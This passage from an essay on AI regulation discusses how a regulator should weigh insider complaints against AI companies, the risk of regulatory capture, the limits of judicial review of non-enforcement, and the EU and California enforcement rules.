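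The regulator should therefore require at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the complainant, such as the server log in the worked case. It should also revise its starting estimate as it learns how complaints turn out. If people discovered the tactic and half of all specific complaints became baseless, the estimate would fall from 30 percent to about 15, below the threshold. Keeping the inquiry confidential until there is something to announce removes much of the reward for a false accusation, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. Some honest companies will still spend time and money answering bad complaints, but a short timetable limits how much.

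The opposite worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI regulators are vulnerable because they depend on companies for access and expertise, and their staff may hope to work for those companies later. The AI Office prefers private dialogue, which may solve problems quickly but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the office has accepted a weak promise.

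In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the agency had refused. An insider therefore usually cannot go to court when a regulator closes a file, although a company can challenge an order it considers too strict.

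A regulator should publish its reasons when it closes a case as well as when it acts, and let the insider comment beforehand. The EU's regulation gives a right to comment to a downstream provider (a firm that builds products on the model) if its complaint led to the proceedings, but not to an insider, who may know much more about the safeguards. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous twelve months, which helps guard against conflicts of interest.

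Having several enforcers also makes capture harder. California's false advertising law (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*) lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue for penalties if the Attorney General will not. Only the Attorney General may seek penalties under SB 53.
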